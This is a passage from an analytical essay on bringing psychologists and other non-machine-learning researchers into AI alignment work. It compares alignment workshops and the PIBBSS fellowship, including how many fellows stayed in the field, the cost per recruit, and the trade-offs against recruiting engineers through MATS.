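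The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) was more technical. Only a few of its 32 recorded sessions were mainly about people or society, including one on measuring how well AI can influence humans.

FAR.AI held its San Diego workshop just before one major machine learning conference and its later Seoul workshop alongside another. That saves machine learning researchers a trip, but psychologists have to make a special one. The *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) took place on July 6, the same day as the economics workshop, so nobody could attend both in person. Conversations in Seoul were off the record by default. This probably made people more candid, but outsiders can't follow the discussion as they can through the security workshop's public notes.

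Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) offers an easier way in. It invited anyone to submit a poster to its tenth annual workshop, a four-day meeting in California in June 2026 (CHAI, 2026). A poster helps a career even less than a workshop paper does, but a newcomer can submit one without knowing the organizers.

| Meeting | Size | Main fields of speakers or organizers | Publication | Repeated? |
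|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science workshop, half a day | Six speakers, attendance not reported | Cognitive science | Organizers' proposal only | First held in 2026 |
| Economics workshop, half a day | Attendance not reported | Economics, computer science | Non-archival papers | No second one announced |
| Bidirectional alignment at CHI, three hours | 30–50 places | Computing, interface design | Proceedings or journal issue planned | Follows two events in 2025 |
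| FAR.AI in London, two days | More than 200 people | Machine learning, policy | Recorded talks | Three workshops in eight months |
| CHAI, four days | Attendance not reported | Open to posters from anyone | Posters | Every year |

None of these organizers seems to have reported joint research that began at a 2026 meeting. It is early to expect papers, but the organizers could already count new projects.

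### Three months with a mentor

The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) gives researchers from other fields a much longer introduction to alignment. Since 2022 it has paired them, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, with alignment researchers for about three months. The organization that runs it now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. The fellowship had 20 fellows in 2022, 18 in 2023 and 12 in 2024, and PIBBSS (2026) reports more than 73 alumni. The organization also planned a winter program for about 20 people in Cape Town, starting in November 2026, that gives fellows $3,000 a month plus accommodation.

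Applicants to PIBBSS send a CV and a personal statement, but they don't need a project. Over several rounds of interviews, PIBBSS helps them develop one and find a mentor. The mentors make the final decision, according to a discussion under Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). This process suits psychologists who don't yet know which alignment problems are open. AISI, by contrast, began its grant application by asking for a description of the problem.

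The 2022 PIBBSS fellows spent six weeks in a reading group before they started, and 14 mentors worked with them. PIBBSS concluded that it hadn't taught them enough machine learning, which made it hard to apply ideas from fields like evolutionary biology to the training of real models. The next year, the fellows shared an office in Prague for six weeks, wrote three progress reports and presented their work at a symposium. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, who ran the program, were considerably more excited about the 2023 fellows' research. But those fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average, so the new format may not be the reason.

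Some of the projects drew on the fellows' backgrounds. Matthew Lutz had studied army ants, which can do things together that no single ant can, and tested whether groups of language models also gain unexpected abilities. Ninell Oldenburg built simulated agents that assume a community has shared rules and infer them from which actions others avoid or punish. Oldenburg then tested whether agents with different initial beliefs end up following the same rules. That work became a refereed conference paper.

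Gabriel Weil, a law professor, studied how courts could make AI companies pay for risks too large to insure. Suppose 1,000 small accidents happen for every disaster that would cost $1 trillion, more than any company could pay. A court could add $1 billion in punitive damages for each small accident, so that the company pays for the disaster in advance. This resembles the argument for making banks liable for fraud. Weil's work contributes to AI policy rather than technical alignment.

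PIBBSS has attracted few social scientists. About seven of the 20 fellows in 2022 came from neuroscience, cognitive science, economics or computational social science, and PIBBSS thought it had done badly at attracting legal and political theorists. In 2023 most projects were about natural systems rather than social ones, and the 2024 projects leaned toward mathematics and the inner workings of neural networks. PIBBSS has shown that researchers from distant fields will come if someone pays and mentors them, but it has much less experience with psychologists who study human judgment.

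### How many fellows stayed

PIBBSS reports that alumni have gone on to Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI and universities. Its best-known recruit is probably Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who joined its longer program for research affiliates and founded Simplex, which studies how AI models represent the world. Ammann noted that Shai's ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began supporting them, so Shai might have succeeded elsewhere.

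*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, is the only outside count of how many fellows stayed in the field. Clay examined 647 people from nine fellowships, 31 of them from PIBBSS, and estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of "working in AI safety" and calls the result a rough indication. The data also cover only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has gone back to biology may not list it. If 80% of the 31 stayed in the field and every other PIBBSS fellow left, only about half of the roughly 50 fellows from the first three years would still be there. Five of the 31 had done another AI safety fellowship before PIBBSS, so PIBBSS didn't introduce them to the subject.

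It is harder to tell what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. PIBBSS believed that it had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows in 2022, because many of them had known little or nothing about AI risk. But that program ended in early September 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Many scientists who had never thought about AI became interested over the following year, and some of the 12 would probably have done so too, even without the fellowship.

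The cost per recruit depends on how many fellows entered the field because of the program. PIBBSS told funders that each additional fellow cost about $30,000. If 12 of 20 fellows did, each recruit cost $50,000. If only four did, each cost $150,000, which is still well below AISI's average grant of about £450,000.

Mentors were mostly positive. Eight of the ten who answered the 2022 survey called mentoring an equally good or better use of their time, and six of eight rated the 2024 results at least seven out of ten. These ratings suggest that the fellows were capable, but they don't show whether the program changed the fellows' careers. PIBBSS decided against publishing a detailed evaluation of the 2022 projects, partly because so much of the work was incomplete.

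No evaluation of PIBBSS seems to have used a comparison group. The obvious choice would be applicants who reached the final interviews but weren't selected. A single year's applicants would be too few. If 12 of 20 fellows and 8 of 20 rejected finalists were still in the field later, a gap that large would occur by chance at least a fifth of the time. With 73 people in each group and the same percentages, it would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so PIBBSS now has enough alumni for a useful comparison if it kept its records.

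### Whether to recruit mathematicians and engineers instead

Kidd, who helps run a larger fellowship called MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 but thought MATS had the better overall strategy. MATS chooses people who fit the needs of established mentors, and most of those it chooses are good at developing existing lines of research. Kidd valued PIBBSS for supporting unusual ideas that other institutions neglect.

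People who already know machine learning can produce results sooner. MATS reports that 75% of the 36 people in a four-month extension in 2024 published something, and that conferences accepted 57% of that work, which suggests that roughly four in ten had a conference paper. But MATS had already selected these people for their skills, and their kind of work usually goes to machine learning conferences. A psychologist's experiment might take longer and end up in a journal, so comparing early conference papers favors engineers even if both kinds of work are equally useful.

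In PIBBSS's first year, fellows who needed academic papers spent time on them instead of writing quick forum posts, so other alignment researchers saw their ideas late or not at all. In response, PIBBSS planned to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives. That would speed up output, but it risks excluding people who intend to return to a university and build a research group there. Clem von Stengel, who ran the 2024 fellowship, thought the field lacked a venue for basic research that fits academic norms.

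PIBBSS has moved some way toward Kidd's position. Ammann was dissatisfied with the research from the first two years and came to think theory needs regular testing on real AI systems. Ammann wanted 10–15% of each group to be machine learning researchers, but worried that more than 20% would spoil the program. PIBBSS also pairs senior academics, who often lack experience running machine learning experiments, with engineers. PrincInt has since advertised two-year jobs on the mathematical foundations of AI at the Fields Institute in Toronto.

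Mathematicians need to learn less than psychologists before they can contribute, and AI may be reducing the difference. Iliad trains people in mathematical alignment research. When someone asked whether a physics degree and some courses in mathematical proof were enough for one of its programs, a reply under Iliad's announcement was that they were, and "Claude can fill in the rest." AI can also help psychologists with programming, though probably less with choosing experiments.

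One commenter on Kidd's post doubted that basic research will matter much, because developers will use easier methods that assume AI improves gradually, even if a better theory exists. This is a serious objection to some of the abstract mathematics that PIBBSS supports, but a weaker one to experiments on raters and judges, since the easier methods also depend on human feedback. Such experiments could also meet the standard that Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind set for theorists at the London workshop, which was to make testable predictions about problems practitioners care about.

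The strongest reason to recruit psychologists anyway is that so few work on alignment. Suppose 100 engineers and two psychologists study human oversight of AI, and the value of each group's work grows with the logarithm of its size. One more engineer adds $\ln(101/100)$, or about 0.01, and one more psychologist adds $\ln(3/2)$, or about 0.41. With these made-up numbers, the psychologist would be the better choice even if the psychologists' work mattered only a tenth as much as the engineers'.

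The advantage shrinks if the psychologist needs two years of help from scarce mentors or if developers ignore the results, and it doesn't guarantee the psychologist a job. Kidd observed that people who connect distant fields often take years to develop and that few AI safety employers are looking for them.
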